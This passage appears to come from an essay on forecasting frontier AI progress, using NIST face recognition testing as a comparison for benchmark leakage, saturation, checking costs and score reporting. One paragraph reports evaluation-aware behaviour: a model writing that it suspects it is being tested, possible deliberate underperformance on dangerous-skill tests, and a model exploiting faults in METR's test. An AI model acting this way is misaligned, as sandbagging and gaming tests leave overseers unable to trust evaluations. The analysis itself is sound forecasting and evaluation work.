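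The cost of checking explains much of the difference between these cases and Epoch AI's office tasks. Suppose a person needs time T to do a job and time r to check a model's attempt, and that the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the person has to start again after every failure, trying the model first takes on average

r + (1 − p) × T,

which saves time whenever p is greater than r/T. For a 40-hour programming job that an automatic test can judge in six minutes of the person's time, the model needs to succeed only once in 400 attempts. For a research plan that takes half as long to review as to write, it has to succeed more than half the time. Proof checkers make r tiny, and an attacker learns at once whether an attack works.

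The fourth premise therefore carries over in a weaker form. Users still get part of the improvement that scores measure, but the delay can range from almost nothing, where work is easy to check, to years, where only an expert can tell good work from bad.

### How frontier models differ from face recognition software

The face recognition software that NIST tests does the same narrow task at the border as in the test, whereas frontier AI models are general. Raji and colleagues trace tests like NIST's, including the FERET evaluations of the 1990s, to a tradition of shared tasks with a tight practical scope, and argue that benchmarks of general ability have stretched that tradition too far. They cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that years of competition over a mushroom dataset seemed to have had no effect on the study of mushrooms. Forecasts of how well a general model will do a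 particular job should therefore be lower than its benchmark score suggests. Forecasters should also put a higher probability on useful abilities that nobody tested for, since a general model can improve at many tasks at once.

The face recognition benchmarks used hidden photographs, whereas the questions in frontier AI benchmarks are partly public. Because questions leak, forecasts of what a model can do should be lower than its scores on old public tests imply. The size of the correction varies. Models know a lot about Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty. That setting is easier than the original's, so this win rate isn't comparable with the one on the original game, but the model clearly hadn't relied only on what it had read about the old game.

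NIST could run software from 2013 and 2018 on the same photographs at the same false positive rate. Frontier AI benchmarks get replaced or revised as models approach the top score, and even an index meant to link them can move by three points for an unchanged model. Forecasts should therefore be wider in both directions, and any acceleration that begins when one version of a test replaces another is suspect.

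A police force may keep a face recognition algorithm for five years, whereas a company that rents an AI model over the internet can switch to a new one in a day. Organisations that want to run a model themselves don't wait long either. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in October 2026. Forecasts of AI adoption should therefore assume much shorter delays than the face recognition record suggests. FAS puts the share of American police departments that use face recognition at 10%, while Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Even with fast updates, organisations still need time to reorganise their work, and an update can change a model's behaviour on a task it used to do well.

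Better face recognition didn't help researchers invent the next algorithm, but frontier models write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. This is a reason to forecast faster progress and, above all, to give very fast progress a higher probability. The size of the effect depends on how much of the research the models can't yet do. If AI does a fraction *a* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when it does 90%.

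Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded from early evidence that AI could not yet automate AI R&D. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes tracking progress by rating more than 60 research tasks from 0 to 5 on how far AI has taken them over. These ratings would help a forecaster more than a single verdict, because the slowest tasks determine how much the whole process can speed up.

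A frontier model may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas face recognition software scores a pair of photographs the same way whether NIST or a border agency supplies them. When Anthropic ran safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Forecasters of conduct, such as how often a model will break rules, should therefore expect worse behaviour in use than in the test. For forecasts of ability, test scores could mislead in either direction. A model could score too low by holding back on a test of dangerous skills, or too high by exploiting faults in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's.

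Given these differences, the fifth premise is only partly true. In frontier AI, new methods still arrive suddenly, tests still saturate or contain errors, and somebody still has to turn a model's output into a result. But frontier AI moves faster than face recognition did, and its tests are less stable. Forecasters can expect similar kinds of surprise, but not at the same speed.

### Four forecasts instead of one

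The safest way to use the record is to stop asking one number to answer several questions. A software company that wants to know how much of its maintenance AI will do by the end of 2027 could write four forecasts:

| Forecast | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | What will the best model score on FrontierCode 2.0 with one attempt per task? | Published results for that version |
| Reliability | What share of AI-written changes will the company's maintainers accept without edits? | The company's merge records |
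| Worst-served group | What is the lowest such share among its projects, offices or working languages? | The same records, broken down |
| Adoption | What share of all merged changes will have no human author? | The same records |

The score will probably be the easiest of the four to predict and the least useful on its own. The company's own records take longer to build up, but they measure what it wants to know.

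In early 2026, Epoch AI published forecasts in roughly this form by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, about tasks in his own job. He estimated a 5% chance that a model could write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of that year, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. For moving an article from a word processor to the organisation's websites, he gave 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. A task counts as done only if he would want to use the result in practice, and he limits the model's help on the article to two rounds of comments. Readers will be able to tell whether he was right, unlike with most of the predictions that companies and experts made about face recognition.

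### Room for a change of pace

A forecast's range should include both a stall and a jump. The slow end can come from face recognition mugshot searches between 2010 and 2014, when misses fell at a rate that would halve them in 12.4 years. Face recognition's fastest halving time, 0.9 years, is too slow to be the fast end for frontier AI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the share of problems missed fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, a halving time of 2.6 months, though the test changed during that period.

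Applied to Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, these rates give very different results a year later:

| Halving time of misses | Taken from | Score after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 years | Mugshot searches, 2010–2014 | 52% |
| 0.9 years | Mugshot searches, 2014–2018 | 76% |
| 2.6 months | FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025–2026 | 98% |

A range as wide as 52% to 98% is still useful, because it gives a company reason not to sign a five-year contract that pays off only at one end. The forecaster can narrow the range with evidence from outside the curve, such as a new training method that has already worked in a neighbouring field, or an audit showing that faulty tasks will keep scores below some ceiling. The forecaster shouldn't narrow it just because the last few points lie on a smooth line. Forecasters should also check their ranges against later results, as anyone can now do with Epoch AI's,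 and widen them if results keep landing outside.

### Tests that stay hidden and get renewed

Hiding a test's questions protects it from leaks, and adding new ones keeps scores from reaching the maximum. But outsiders can't find mistakes in hidden questions, as FrontierMath showed, and scores on new questions can't be compared with earlier scores unless the tester runs the same models on both sets. NIST did this with its mugshots in 2018. A benchmark's owner could follow NIST's example by keeping part of the old test in use, giving independent auditors access to the questions, and publishing the retired ones.

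New questions should also resemble the work that people want done. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), researchers from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, propose a way to achieve this in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. They observe that AI often does worse in real use than in laboratory tests, and suspect that unrealistic test scenarios are part of the reason. They asked specialists in financial services to describe actual uses of AI, such as drafting credit memos and reports of suspicious transactions, along with who is affected and how to measure success. A language model then expanded the answers into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed each stage. The scenarios are meant for building tests and have produced no scores yet, so we don't know whether they predict performance in a bank better than existing benchmarks do.

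### An operating point for every score

NIST publishes its 1:1 miss rates together with a false match rate. For searches, it reports misses counted by rank separately from misses measured at a set false positive rate. Frontier AI scores also need to be reported with their conditions, of which there are more: the test version, the number of attempts, the tools, the budget, the treatment of cheating and the judge. Costa cites research showing that the same answers can get different scores from different AI judges, and that results can shift with the order of the questions.

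The required success rate matters most. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives about 20 seconds. That last figure is an extrapolation, which a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort, and the curve may have the wrong shape so far from the middle. Still, an employer who needs 99% reliability but relies on the 12-hour figure is making the same mistake as a police force that relies on a rank-one score and lets the software act alone.

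The closest counterpart to a false match is wrong work that the model presents as finished and the reviewer accepts. Benchmarks seldom report it because most score both a wrong answer and an admission of failure as zero. A tester could instead let models decline tasks, limit the share of submitted work that may be wrong to, for example, one in 100, and report how many tasks each model completes within that limit. Two models with equal scores today might then score very differently, as many face recognition algorithms did when NIST made the threshold stricter.
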